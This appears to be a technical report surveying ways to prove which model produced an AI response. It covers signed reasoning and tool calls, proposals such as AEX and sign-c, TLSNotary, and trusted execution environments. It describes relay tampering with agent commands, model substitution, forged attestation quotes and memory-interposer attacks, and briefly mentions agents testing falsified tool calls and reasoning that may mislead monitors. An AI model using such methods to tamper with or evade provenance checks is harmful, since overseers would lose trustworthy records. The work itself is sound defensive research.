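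Some thinking blocks contain no reasoning. Between tool calls, several recent Claude models write progress updates for the person watching, and these also arrive in signed thinking blocks. When summaries are on, nothing distinguishes these updates from reasoning, so a monitor could mistake them for the model's private thoughts. If a reply is cut off, the last block may contain only a fixed sentence saying that this part of the response was interrupted.

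The lack of original reasoning text would matter in an investigation like the one in July, where agents openly discussed their tests of falsified tool calls in their raw reasoning. An outside customer would have had only the summaries, which might have omitted those remarks. Even the raw text wouldn't settle every question about motive, because in research cited by Ansari, models' written reasoning did not reflect how they reached their answers.

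### Could regulators extend the existing mechanism?

Ansari's study, published in September 2026, rates twenty mechanisms by how close they are to use. It defines tool-call signing as the model platform cryptographically signing each call. A verifier could later confirm which model issued the call, which tool and arguments it specified, and that nobody had tampered with the call. If the model reasoned before the call, the signature would also bind that reasoning to it.

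The study rates this mechanism "currently deployable" because Anthropic and Google already have a version in commercial use. The rating means only that the underlying technology is in production, and it may not give regulators everything in the mechanism's definition. A second rater, who independently scored seven of the mechanisms, rated this one a step further from use.

Ansari expects that other providers could adopt Anthropic's or Google's version if regulators required provider-authenticated signing within 6 to 12 months. Ansari judges this from the existing products and doesn't measure the work involved. The expectation is plausible for protected reasoning, which OpenAI arguably has already. Ansari counts OpenAI as lacking the mechanism because its checks on tool-call format aren't cryptographic, but its encrypted reasoning items serve much the same purpose as Anthropic's thinking blocks.

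The estimate is less convincing for tool calls. Anthropic documents a signature on the reasoning before a call, but not on the call's arguments. Google puts a signature next to the first call, but not next to the calls made in parallel with it. Even if every provider were required to copy these designs, a verifier could not confirm the arguments of each call, so a relay could still replace a command.

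Ansari concedes that the complete mechanism, including verification by third parties, would need further specification. Judging by the gaps in the current designs, the specification would have to state exactly which text the signature covers, include every parallel call, and bind each call to its request and to a particular model version. The mechanism would also need a public key, as would publicly verifiable signatures on full responses. The study also describes a stronger mechanism, a hardware-backed certificate that ties each output to its input and the model's weights. No provider in the study offers one, and Ansari puts it in a category that typically needs another five to ten years of research.

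## Proposals for signing the whole response

A provider could sign every complete response and publish the matching public key. Anyone who kept the response and its signature could then check who issued it without asking the provider.

An honest relay may reorder a response's fields when it decodes and re-encodes it, regroup the pieces of a streamed reply, or remove a phone number because a company's privacy rules require it. A signature over the provider's exact bytes fails after any of these changes, just as it would after an attack, so a harness that rejected every response with a failed signature would block honest traffic.

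### Canonicalisation

Canonicalisation means converting data to one agreed form before hashing or signing it. For example, these two lines contain the same arguments for a tool call:

`{"path": "build", "depth": 1}`

`{"depth":1.0,"path":"build"}`

Two lines of JSON can hold the same data but differ in their bytes, which gives them different hashes. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), a published specification, sorts the field names, removes optional spaces and writes each number in only one way. If both lines become `{"depth":1,"path":"build"}`, they have the same hash. If a relay changes "build" to "src", the canonical form changes and the signature fails.

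If the signed form of a response leaves something out, an intermediary can change it without breaking the signature. But anything the form keeps can cause a genuine response to fail verification. The proposals differ mainly in what they keep.

### AEX

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes an extension to existing model interfaces. The caller adds an "attestation" field to the request, and the response includes a signed object in a field of the same name. The rest of both messages is unchanged.

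The signed object contains two hashes, called commitments. The request commitment covers the canonical request and an optional nonce. The caller can choose to cover the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. The last option also records which of those fields were absent, so a relay can't quietly add a list of tools to a request that had none. The output commitment is a hash of the canonical response. The provider signs both commitments together to tie the response to the request.

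A streamed reply arrives in chunks, and AEX links them in a hash chain. If Cᵢ is the chunk at position i and ‖ means joining end to end, then

Hᵢ = SHA-256("AEX-CHUNK-V1" ‖ i ‖ JCS(Cᵢ))

chain₀ = SHA-256("AEX-STREAM-V1" ‖ r ‖ e)

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

Here e is the commitment to the request the service actually ran, which may include changes such as filled-in default settings. If the service reports no changes, e equals r. The provider signs the last chain value and sends the signature with the last chunk.

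Suppose a model outputs "Both tests did not pass" in four chunks, and a relay changes the second chunk and drops the third. The harness then receives "Both tests now pass".

| Position | Chunk the provider hashed | Chunk the harness hashes | Chain values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Both tests" | "Both tests" | Match |
| 2 | " did" | " now" | Differ |
| 3 | " not" | " pass" | Differ |
| 4 | " pass" | None | The harness has no fourth value |

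The harness's final value doesn't match the signed one, so it rejects the reply. Dropping " not" alone would also fail, because " pass" would then be third, where the provider had hashed " not". The relay can recompute the chain for its own version, but it can't sign the result with the provider's key.

The provider can also sign intermediate values, called checkpoints. With a checkpoint after the first chunk, the harness could confirm "Both tests" even if the connection then broke. Without one, the harness can't confirm any text until the response ends. Harnesses that start running tool calls while a reply is still arriving would have to wait for the signature or act on unverified text.

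### Receipts for permitted changes

The chain also changes if a relay merges two chunks without altering a word. AEX handles this with signed receipts. The provider signs a receipt for its original output, and the relay signs another that links the hash of the original to the hash of its own version. Similar receipts cover changes to the request. The harness checks that each receipt starts from the hash the previous one ended with, and that it trusts every signer. A company can therefore let its own relay remove phone numbers without the harness treating each redaction as tampering.

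The harness doesn't need the original text, which protects whatever the relay removed. But a relay with permission to redact could also replace a command and issue a valid receipt for the change. An investigator would learn from the receipt that the relay had changed the response, but not what the change was, and could ask for the original.

Guan lists several things that a valid attestation does not prove:

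- that the response is true
- that the provider used a particular set of model weights
- that the provider added no hidden prompt, retrieved documents or policy text
- that the client can see every intermediate version of the output
- that a permitted change was correct, reasonable or as small as possible

An attestation also doesn't show which words the model sampled, only what the provider returned. If the provider's software forces part of the output to fit a grammar, or adds a summary written by another model, the signature covers that text too.

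This would still clear the model in the invented example of the deleted build folder. The provider's signature would cover the command that lists the folder, so the relay's deletion command would fail the check. The harness's connection notice would have no provider signature.

An investigator needs the complete response object to check a signature. Claude Code's session files don't store that object whole, so the harness would also have to save the original response.

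Guan tested a prototype on one computer, with a simulator in place of a real model. Verification succeeded in all 100 timed runs, and checking a simple response took a median of about half a millisecond. The test shows that the design works in software, but not how it would perform with real relays.

### sign-c

Luo and colleagues propose a narrower scheme, sign-c, which signs only the parts of a response that make the harness act. They propose it to counter an attack in which their relay altered fixes. The altered fixes failed a hidden security check in 69.0% of Django test cases, compared with 10.5% without interference.

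The scheme adds two programs. A gateway in front of the model signs each response, and a small local program, called a shim, checks the signature before the harness receives the response. The gateway signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s identifies the session, t is the turn, q is the request and c is the part of the response that the harness executes. H is a hash function. The function κ reduces a response to its tool calls, in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments, plus the reason the model stopped. The shim recomputes b from what it received and accepts the response only if the signature is valid and every part matches. Including the session and turn prevents a relay from reusing an old signed command. The shim signs outgoing requests too, so the gateway can detect a changed request.

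A relay could delete the signature so that the shim treats the response as an ordinary unsigned one. Pinning prevents this by storing the provider's public key in the shim in advance, along with a rule that responses on this route are always signed. The shim then treats a missing signature as a failure, and the relay's only remaining option is to stop forwarding, which the user would notice. Pinning works only if the key and the rule reach the user by a path the relay doesn't control, so it doesn't protect a user who downloads the shim from the relay's operator.

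The team tested sign-c on new-api, a popular open-source relay program, using its own gateway in place of the provider's. The shim rejected every altered response, including 353 altered solutions from APPS and 58 from Django. It rejected none of 694 unaltered responses from AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks. Signing, checking and optional encryption together added 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167%, to a median model time of 17.8 seconds.

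The team found no false rejections in 694 responses for relays that reorder fields and change spacing, but it did not test regrouped streams or conversion between two providers' formats. Even for the tested changes, the true rate of false rejections could still be about 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false rejection.

Rejecting an altered response also doesn't recover the original. Under attack with sign-c in place, agents completed 80.9% of their AgentDojo tasks, compared with 87.2% when there was no attack.

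The signature does not cover the model's prose. Luo and colleagues left it out because relays often reformat prose, so signing it caused false rejections. This suits a user who wants to block unauthorised commands, but it is much less useful to an overseer looking for refusals, admissions or lies, which are mostly in the prose. The optional encryption hides the prose from the relay but gives an investigator no signature to check later.

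### What the schemes borrow from email

Email has a similar problem, since messages pass through servers that neither the sender nor the recipient controls. With DKIM, a standard for signing email, the sender's mail domain signs the message body and selected headers. It publishes the public key in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, where the receiving server looks it up. Servers along the way can still read the address and add their own headers. Luo and colleagues apply the same idea to relays, which need to read the model's name to forward a request but don't need to change the command in the response.

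A provider's signature shows that the provider vouches for a response, but not that a particular model wrote it. Similarly, a DKIM signature on an email shows which domain took responsibility for the message, but not who typed it.

*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) adapts two more email standards. One lets a domain list the servers that may send its mail, and the other lets it publish a policy for messages that fail the checks. The draft's equivalents are a signed register of each provider's addresses, keys and models, and a DNS record in which a provider can declare that it signs everything. A missing signature from a provider that has declared this counts as a failure, as with sign-c's pinning.

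Each signature, or seal, covers the names of the provider and the model, the time, a hash of the request, a random identifier chosen by the client, and the content. The request hash would expose a relay that added instructions to a prompt. The client reports such a change but does not reject the response, because relays often add instructions for legitimate reasons.

The seal can also expose a substituted model. A relay that sends a request to a cheaper model can't forge a seal with the expensive model's name. It can pass on the original seal, which names the cheaper model, or remove it, but a missing seal counts as a failure if the provider has declared that it signs everything. This works only if providers use precise model names. If one name covers several versions, the provider can switch between them and the seal will still be valid.

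For a response sent in one piece, Flores's seal covers the exact body after decompression. Flores avoids canonicalising the content because checking programs that each had to extract the model's text might differ on whether to include tool calls or reasoning, and so give opposite results for the same seal. For a stream, the provider publishes a rule for which parts to join and sign. The draft's two example rules include only the visible text, so under either one a relay could replace a streamed command and the seal would still verify.

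### Lifecycle attestation and the standing of the drafts

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain of signed statements. The developer signs a hash of the training data, then a hash of the model's weights that refers back to the data. Another statement links the weights to a particular deployment and its signing key. That key signs a hash of each output, together with a hash of the prompt, the model's version and a nonce.

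The chain would make it harder for a provider to later change its account of a model, because the statements refer to one another. It would not prove that the named weights produced a given output, because the provider makes the statements about its own systems and customers of a closed model have no copy of the weights to compare with the hash.

The table shows what each design protects in the response itself.

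| Design | What the signature covers | Harmless changes it tolerates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEX | The complete response, including tool calls | Field order and spacing; others with a receipt | Nothing in the response |
| sign-c | Tool calls and the reason for stopping | Field order and spacing | The prose |
| AIRP seal, single response | The complete body | Compression | Nothing in the body |
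| AIRP seal, stream under the example rules | The visible text | Regrouped chunks | Tool calls and reasoning |
| Lifecycle attestation | The exact output | None described | Nothing in the output |

Flores and Sharif published their proposals as Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit one. A draft lapses after six months unless someone replaces it, and readers may cite it only as "work in progress", according to its opening notice. Sharif's version expired on October 2, 2026. An earlier version of Flores's draft, *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), was an individual submission that had not entered any of the streams through which the IETF publishes documents. The IETF also hosts a competing draft for signed receipts that each issuer links in a hash chain. None of these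 drafts is a standard, and a provider that adopted one today could not be sure that others would follow.

Flores has published an open-source program that checks seals and a mock provider for testing it. The program doesn't yet check the preliminary seal that is supposed to arrive before a streamed reply, and nobody operates a real register.

### Proofs that need no change by the provider

A user can get some evidence without the provider's help. An ordinary TLS connection isn't enough, because both ends hold the same secret keys once it is open. The user could fabricate a record of the exchange that an outsider couldn't distinguish from a real one. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a modified version of TLS that signs the data, but every website would have to upgrade to it.

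TLSNotary, open-source software from the Ethereum Foundation, adds another party, called a notary. The user's computer and the notary each hold part of the secret keys and run the connection together, so the user can't forge the server's replies alone. The provider's server handles it like a normal connection. The notary never reads the text, but signs a commitment to it at the end. The user can then show a verifier the prompt and the answer while hiding the account key.

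In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) applied this to language model calls. A short exchange with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.80 seconds directly and 2.46 seconds with a notary, rising to 6.61 seconds by the 32nd message. The time grows because each request resends the whole conversation, and a larger exchange needs more preparation. The team reports a typical slowdown of less than threefold, but four of the five models they tested exceeded that by the 32nd message, and the fastest model was nearly eight times slower.

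The tests used prompts of 500 bytes, far smaller than a coding agent's. The public notary accepted only 4 KB of outgoing data per session, and the team's own notaries accepted 64 KB. The roughly 8 KB block that Claude Code puts at the start of its first user message would by itself exceed the public notary's limit.

Grigor and colleagues also ran their tests on fast cloud connections. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) reports times for more ordinary connections. With a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response, the standard method took 3.6 seconds on fibre and 14.5 seconds on cable, largely because the user's computer first uploads about 30 MB of cryptographic material. In a newer method, the verifier relays the encrypted connection to the server. This took 1.0 seconds on fibre and 1.6 seconds on cable, but relaying makes the result depend more on trusting the verifier and its network.

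The software is not yet mature. TLSNotary has released a first beta version, but the May 2026 roadmap from its developer, PSE, listed support for TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, as paused. Peer, a payments service that had used such proofs in production, moved to protected hardware to cut the wait from about thirty seconds to less than one second.

TLSNotary also proves less about the model than a provider's signature would. A proof shows what the connected server returned. If that server is a relay, the proof authenticates the relay's version, including any command the relay altered. Grigor and colleagues reached GPT-4o through a service called RedPill, so a proof from that test would show only what RedPill sent, which could differ from what OpenAI's model wrote.

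The method is most useful against a dishonest operator who connects directly to the provider and might edit the transcript afterwards. Such an operator could still repeat a request ten times and present only the best answer. They could also present an old proof as new, because Grigor and colleagues' system doesn't check when a proof was made. If the notary colluded with the operator, it could sign a false record.

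### Objections to signing everything

A provider could run a cheap model, name an expensive one and still produce a valid signature. Flores accepts this but argues that the signature at least gives the customer evidence that the provider can't easily disown. This evidence would help if someone later discovered the substitution by other means, such as leaked records or the statistical tests that Wu and colleagues ran, but the signature itself would not reveal it. Universal signing therefore protects much better against relays than against providers.

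Signatures can become harder to verify over time. Sharif recommends replacing the keys that sign outputs at least monthly and removing each old key from the public list 30 days later. An investigator who opened a case after three months would have to get the key from the provider's archive, unless someone had saved a copy. Sharif's draft also handles a stolen key by removing it from the list early, after which clients must reject everything it signed.

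In Flores's draft, signatures made before a routine key replacement remain valid. If a provider reports a key as stolen, however, every signature made with it becomes invalid, whatever its date, because a thief could backdate a forgery. This rule also lets a provider disown an embarrassing response by falsely reporting a theft, since outsiders can't tell whether the theft was real. Flores recommends that clients save their original verdict and the register they used. A public, append-only log of past registers would be better evidence, but the draft leaves that to future work.

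Signatures can also reveal private information. A hash hides a long, unpredictable text, but an observer can guess a short one by hashing likely candidates. If a prompt asks for a yes or no, two guesses may be enough. In AEX, a random nonce protects the request commitment but isn't included in the output commitment for a response sent in one piece, so the client can reduce the risk more easily for prompts than for short answers. In 2023 the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, which called on AI companies to sign their models' text, warned that records of prompts and context could reveal too much about what users had submitted.

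A related drawback is the loss of deniability. Someone whose conversation with a chatbot leaks can now say that the text is fake, but a provider's signature over the prompt and the answer would make that claim much harder to believe. Although the signature would not show who typed the prompt, the content often would.

People who only want protection from a relay can keep deniability. The provider and the user could share a secret key that the relay doesn't have, and use a message authentication code instead of a signature. Such a code can't prove anything to outsiders, which investigators and auditors need to do, so it would make sense to let customers choose public signatures for agent runs that someone may later have to examine, and to leave private conversations unsigned.

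### Why providers have not adopted it

No major provider appears to sign its full responses. In August 2026, Flores knew of no provider that did. The public documentation of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI describes protection for reasoning, but no whole-response signature that outsiders could check.

Signing takes too little computing time to explain this. One signature took a median of 57 microseconds in Luo and colleagues' tests. Managing keys, supporting old ones and agreeing on a format would take more work, but providers already do similar work to protect reasoning. That protection serves their own interest in preventing distillation, while signed responses would mainly benefit customers and outside investigators.

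Providers may also see disadvantages in signing responses. A signature would be lasting evidence that a model gave a harmful answer, or that the provider had switched to a different version of the model. It would also let one customer share an answer that others could trust without paying for their own. Such sharing is probably a minor concern for coding agents, because their responses depend on a particular project and have little value to anyone else.

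A provider that signed its tool calls could show that a relay had inserted a destructive command, and so avoid blame for it. It would not have to wait for its competitors, because sign-c protects each route separately as soon as one provider and its users install it. Harness developers could start before any provider does, because Flores's checking program accepts unsigned responses and reports them as unsigned, unless the provider has declared that it signs everything.

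## Running the model or the relay in a trusted execution environment

Even if a provider signs its responses, the customer has to trust the provider about what ran on its servers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can supply evidence about the software, backed by the processor's manufacturer. A TEE is a protected part of a computer that the computer's operating system and administrators should not be able to read or alter. The processor blocks their access and, in many designs, also encrypts the TEE's memory.

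*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) lists the main designs for servers. Intel's SGX protects a region of memory called an enclave, which holds a single program or part of one. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so existing software can run with few changes.

### Remote attestation for one response

Suppose a provider runs its model server in a TEE, and a user wants evidence that one particular response came from that server. The process has six steps:

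1. The machine starts up in stages, and each stage hashes the next piece of software before running it. A register R collects the hashes by the rule R ← H(R ‖ H(x)), where x is the next piece. The final value is the measurement m, which changes if anyone alters a piece or the order of the pieces.
2. The model server creates a key pair inside the environment. The secret key sk never leaves it.
3. The user sends a nonce n.
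4. The server computes d = H(n ‖ pk), where pk is its public key, and passes d to the hardware. The hardware signs m and d together with its attestation key. The signed result is called a quote.
5. The user follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the chip maker's root key.
6. The user sends a request q. The model produces a response r, and the server returns it with the signature σ = Sign(sk, H(q) ‖ H(r)).

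The details vary by manufacturer. In AMD's version, a small security processor on the chip signs the report, which includes a measurement of the virtual machine's initial memory and the version of the security processor's firmware (Shen and Qin, 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*).

Each check the user makes catches a different kind of cheating.

| What a dishonest operator does | Which check fails |
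|---|---|
| Runs modified server software | The measurement differs from the expected one |
| Presents last month's quote | The quote contains the wrong nonce |
| Makes up a quote without a TEE | No certificate leads to the chip maker |
| Signs the response with a different key | The key doesn't match the hash in the quote |
| Edits the response after the server signed it | The signature σ is invalid |

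One quote can cover many responses, because the server can sign them all with the same key. Anyone who later receives the request, the response, the signature, the public key, the nonce and the quote can repeat the checks.

### A quote that leaves out the output key

If step 4 leaves out the public key, the quote covers only the measurement and the nonce. A dishonest operator can then start the genuine server in a genuine TEE, pass on the user's nonce and receive a valid quote. Meanwhile, the operator creates a key pair on an ordinary machine and uses it to sign text from a cheaper model or text that a person typed.

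A user can verify that the measurement is correct, the nonce is fresh, the certificates lead to the chip maker, and the signature matches the key the operator supplied. These checks are evidence that the right software was running somewhere, but not that it produced the response.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026, *Poster*) exploited a similar gap between two pieces of evidence in dstack, a toolkit for running ordinary software in Intel's TEEs. They presented a graphics processor's attestation from a different computer as if it were their own.

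Including the key in the quote doesn't help if the measured program will sign any text the operator gives it. As Xie and colleagues point out, attestation identifies code but doesn't show that the code is harmless. Someone has to read the source and confirm that it produces the expected measurement. Confirming the measurement requires a reproducible build, which compiles the source to the same bytes every time.

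### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs the larger models behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices. Apple built it for privacy. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, nobody but the user should be able to read a request, not even Apple staff with administrative access.

Apple records the measurements of all PCC software in a public, append-only log. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the attested measurements of a few servers against the log and encrypts the request so that only matching servers can read it. Load balancers and other machines in the data center don't have the keys to decrypt it. Apple publishes the software image of every production release within 90 days of logging it, so researchers can inspect what the servers run. It publishes source code for only part of the system, so researchers have to examine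 the rest in compiled form.

When the device sends a request, the user therefore has good reason to believe that it is communicating with software on the public list. But the user doesn't appear to receive a signed receipt that could later prove to someone else what the model answered.

The privacy rules also remove evidence an investigator might want. PCC servers delete a user's data after returning the response and have no general-purpose logging. In a dispute over whether a response was altered, the provider would have no stored copy to compare with the transcript.

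Apple (2026) announced on June 8 that some new workloads would run on Google Cloud, the first use of PCC outside Apple's own data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware as NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan chip, which Google Cloud uses to protect the integrity of startup. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the service was still in preview and that Apple was still running its own servers alongside it.

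Google controls the machines, while Apple decides which software its devices will accept. A single provider usually does both. Dividing these powers would make it harder for a dishonest employee at either company to run false software unnoticed.

### Confidential computing on NVIDIA processors

Large models do most of their computation on graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting only the main processor would leave much of the work exposed. In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, a TEE on an Intel or AMD processor exchanges encrypted data with the GPU. Chutes, which has built such a system, says that on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs the driver encrypts the data and places it in a shared buffer. The GPU then copies it into a protected region of its own memory and decrypts it there.

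The user now needs evidence from both the main processor and the GPU. Intel offers a combined check in which its service verifies the main processor's quote, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service, and includes NVIDIA's signed result in its reply. Both pieces of evidence must also come from the same machine, a requirement that the attack on dstack got around.

NVIDIA's mode, like PCC, mainly protects private data during processing. Its attestation describes a machine's state and doesn't cover any particular response, so a company that wants to offer proof of origin has to add an output key and bind it to the main processor's quote.

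Outsiders can check only part of NVIDIA's confidential computing design, because only the driver's kernel module is open source. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the design from scattered documents and experiments, though the researchers could only make informed guesses about some components. They reported several security findings to NVIDIA.

Some services give evidence for individual responses. Xie and colleagues describe an open-source gateway from OpenGradient that runs in a TEE and signs a hash of each response. The user can keep the signed hash as a receipt and show it to others. But the model runs elsewhere, and the gateway can change content before returning it, so the receipt proves what the gateway returned but not necessarily what the provider sent.

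### AEGIS, a relay in an enclave

In June 2026, Xie and colleagues published AEGIS, a design that protects the user from a dishonest relay operator and needs no changes by the provider. An enclave handles the text of requests and responses, while the operator's ordinary server still checks accounts, chooses which provider account to use and does the billing.

Before first use, the user or the user's coding agent reads the enclave's source code, rebuilds it and records the measurement. The operator must enter each release in a public log, which makes it hard to secretly give one user a special version. The sidecar, a small program on the user's machine, checks the enclave at the start of each session. The enclave's quote must contain the expected measurement, the sidecar's nonce and a hash of the certificate for the encrypted connection between the two. The sidecar sends nothing until all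 three match.

The enclave forwards the request and returns the response without changing a byte of either. It takes the provider's address from a list in its measured software. The operator can choose among three approved routes but can't supply an address or see the text.

This prevents the relay from rewriting commands and makes it harder to substitute a model, because the model's name is part of the request, which the operator can't edit. When the team had the operator's server specify a different model, the enclave still sent the user's original request. However, one of the approved routes leads to OpenRouter, which is itself a relay, and AEGIS can't guarantee what happens to the text there.

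The encrypted connection protects each piece of a streamed response as it arrives, so a harness can act on an early tool call without the wait that AEX imposes.

The team measured the delay with a local program in place of the provider:

| Measurement | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Small request through AEGIS | 5.7 ms |
| Small request through the same relay code without an enclave | 3.7 ms |
| 1 MB request through AEGIS | 52 ms |
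| 4 MB request through AEGIS | 183 ms |

Opening a session takes another 12 milliseconds. A model call takes about a second, so users would hardly notice the delay for small requests. The delay grows over a long agent run because each call resends a longer conversation.

### Whom an AEGIS user still has to trust

The enclave code that handles the text is only 851 lines long, short enough to be practical to review. To test this, the team planted ten faults, one at a time, and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. One of the faults Codex missed gave the operator control of the model's name in the request, so a user who relied on Codex alone could have approved a relay that substitutes models.

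The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so its users also have to trust Amazon. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, which uses TEEs, explains that Nitro doesn't encrypt memory and doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. This matters less when the suspect is the relay operator, who only rents the machine.

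Xie and colleagues assume that the provider is honest. The enclave accepts any valid public certificate for the provider's address, so a compromised certificate authority could help an attacker impersonate the provider. The operator can still see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces, and can sometimes use them to reconstruct part of a streamed response.

AEGIS also produces no receipt. The harness receives the provider's exact text, but if it later saves different text, an investigator can't use the expired session to show the change. The team suggests adding signed receipts for users who need to check responses later.

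| System | Main purpose | Evidence for one response |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's PCC | Privacy | No receipt described |
| NVIDIA's confidential computing | Privacy | None unless a service adds an output key |
| OpenGradient's gateway | Privacy and proof of what the gateway returned | A signed hash |
| AEGIS | Privacy and protection from changes by the relay | Protection during the session, but no receipt |

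### Physical attacks on memory

All of these systems depend on the hardware protecting the secrets stored in it. In late 2025, researchers published three attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that extracted secrets from TEEs or altered their data. In each one, the attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot.

The attacks exploit a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. With the same key, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An attacker who can recognise repeated values can sometimes work out a secret without breaking the encryption. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, manufacturers dropped this protection on servers to increase the amount of memory they could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB.

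The equipment is cheap. The Hacker News (2025) puts the cost at less than $50 for Battering RAM and about $1,000 for WireTap. Both worked on systems with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the method to the newer DDR5, using a device that Chuang and colleagues built from secondhand parts for under $1,000.

TEE.fail extracted a key that Intel processors use to certify their attestation keys, from a machine that was fully up to date by Intel's standards. With this key, the team could sign quotes for software that had never run in a TEE, and they passed NVIDIA's attestation for a chatbot interface running without protection. An attacker could do the same for a model server, putting any measurement and output key into the quote, and all the checks in the first table would pass.

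On AMD's processors, researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. A key used to sign a model's outputs would be the same kind of secret, and someone who stole it could sign invented responses even though the attestation quote was genuine and correctly bound to the key.

The attacker needs physical access to a machine and control of its operating system. A relay operator who rents a server in a guarded data center lacks physical access, but a provider that owns its servers has it. Attestation is therefore weaker evidence about whether the provider itself lied about its model. If the user accepts a quote from any genuine Intel processor, securing the provider's own machines is also not enough, because an attacker can use a key from a machine elsewhere.

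### How the manufacturers replied

Intel did not treat the attacks as flaws to repair because physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope for its products (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Chutes reports that NVIDIA also considers devices attached to the connections between its GPUs out of scope.

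Their position is consistent with how they describe the products, which rely on the data center for physical security. But many services tell users that the hardware removes the need to trust the operator, and the attacks show that this is false when the operator has physical possession of the machine.

Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption with a software update to the processor, according to Chuang and colleagues. Sakurai considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026.

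### Proof of where a machine is

In the meantime, companies have started to add evidence about who controls a machine. Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, has an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. The user checks that this identifier matches the one in the attestation. A key stolen from an outside machine fails the check because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier. In tests, the check added about five milliseconds. Intel now ships a similar feature for its processors.

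*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Microsoft's cloud signs a statement that a protected virtual machine is running there. When the paper was written, Google's cloud offered no equivalent for ordinary TDX machines, so someone could run Google's published firmware at home and produce an attestation that looked as if it came from a Google data center. Converge Digest reports that Apple keeps cryptographically verifiable inventories of PCC hardware, which provide an additional safeguard.

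These proofs protect against outsiders who pretend to run a machine in a secure data center, but not against the organisation that signs them. If a provider signs for its own servers, an investigator who doubts the provider still has to trust it. A signature from a separate data center operator is better evidence, as long as the operator and the provider don't collude.

### Attacks that need no physical access

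Researchers have also found attacks that physical security can't prevent. Shen and Qin used only software to attack AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker must control the host machine and be able to replace its firmware, which a cloud operator can do remotely.

AMD had designed these processors so that stealing a key from old firmware would not compromise newer versions. Each chip contains a root secret, from which it derives a chain of values by repeated hashing:

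sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Newer firmware receives a value closer to the root and can compute the older values from it, but older firmware can't reverse the hash to compute the newer ones. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret, so they could sign valid attestation reports for any firmware version. Installing an update doesn't protect a user from an attacker who already has that secret. A verifier's safest response is to stop accepting reports from this generation of chips.

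The attack's first step uses a flaw that AMD acknowledged in 2021 without publishing technical details. AMD issued a new security notice about that step in May 2026. Shen and Qin demonstrated the complete attack only on Milan processors, so their result isn't evidence that later generations have the same flaw.

Intel's *TDXRay* (April 2026) reports that a malicious cloud host may be able to infer private data from a TDX machine by observing its use of shared hardware, such as the processor's cache. This is less serious for proof of origin because the main risk is to privacy, although a carelessly written signing program might also reveal its key. Intel says programs can avoid such leaks by following its guidance.

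### What the measurement doesn't cover

Attestation identifies only the code and configuration that the system measures. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the example of hardware tables that the host passes to a virtual machine at startup. These tables can contain code that runs with access to the machine's protected memory. According to the post, Google Cloud customers had no signed reference values to check the tables against. A host could therefore have changed what the machine did without changing the measurements that users checked.

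Attestation also doesn't show whether text changed after it left the environment. An output signature can reveal such a change if the harness has saved the signed response. The signature covers a prefill only as part of the request, so an investigator also needs the full request to separate the prefill from the model's continuation.

Attesting the model server does not show what the harness did with the model's output, so it would not have exposed the substituted commands in the July incident. Zhou (2026) similarly argues in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that even agents running entirely in a TEE need tamper-evident records and a check on which tools they acquire.

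A correct software measurement doesn't show that the server used the advertised model. Servers often load a model's weights from separate data files after startup, which could let an operator replace a large model with a smaller one without changing the measurement. To guard against this, the measured software must hash the weights and either reject unexpected ones or include the hash in the signed evidence. Apple protects the integrity of PCC's model files in the same way as PCC's code, but describes its public log as a list of code measurements.

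A hash of the weights is useful only if someone can connect it to a known model. Anyone can hash the published files of an open model. For a closed model, an outside evaluator could record the hash during testing, and users could later check that their responses came from the same weights. The evidence would then tie a response to its request and to a particular set of weights, as the hardware-backed certificate in Ansari's study is meant to do.

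## Recomputing the output to test whether the model wrote it

Anyone with a trusted copy of a model can test whether the model wrote a recorded reply. They run the copy on the recorded conversation and check, at each position in the reply, whether the model would have produced the recorded token. This requires the model's weights and more detailed records than most transcripts contain, but no signature or special hardware.

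### One pass over the recorded text

A model generates a 500-token reply in about 500 sequential passes because each token depends on the ones before it. A verifier already has all 500 tokens, so it can feed the prompt and reply to the model together and get the model's next-token scores at every position in a single pass, called a prefill.

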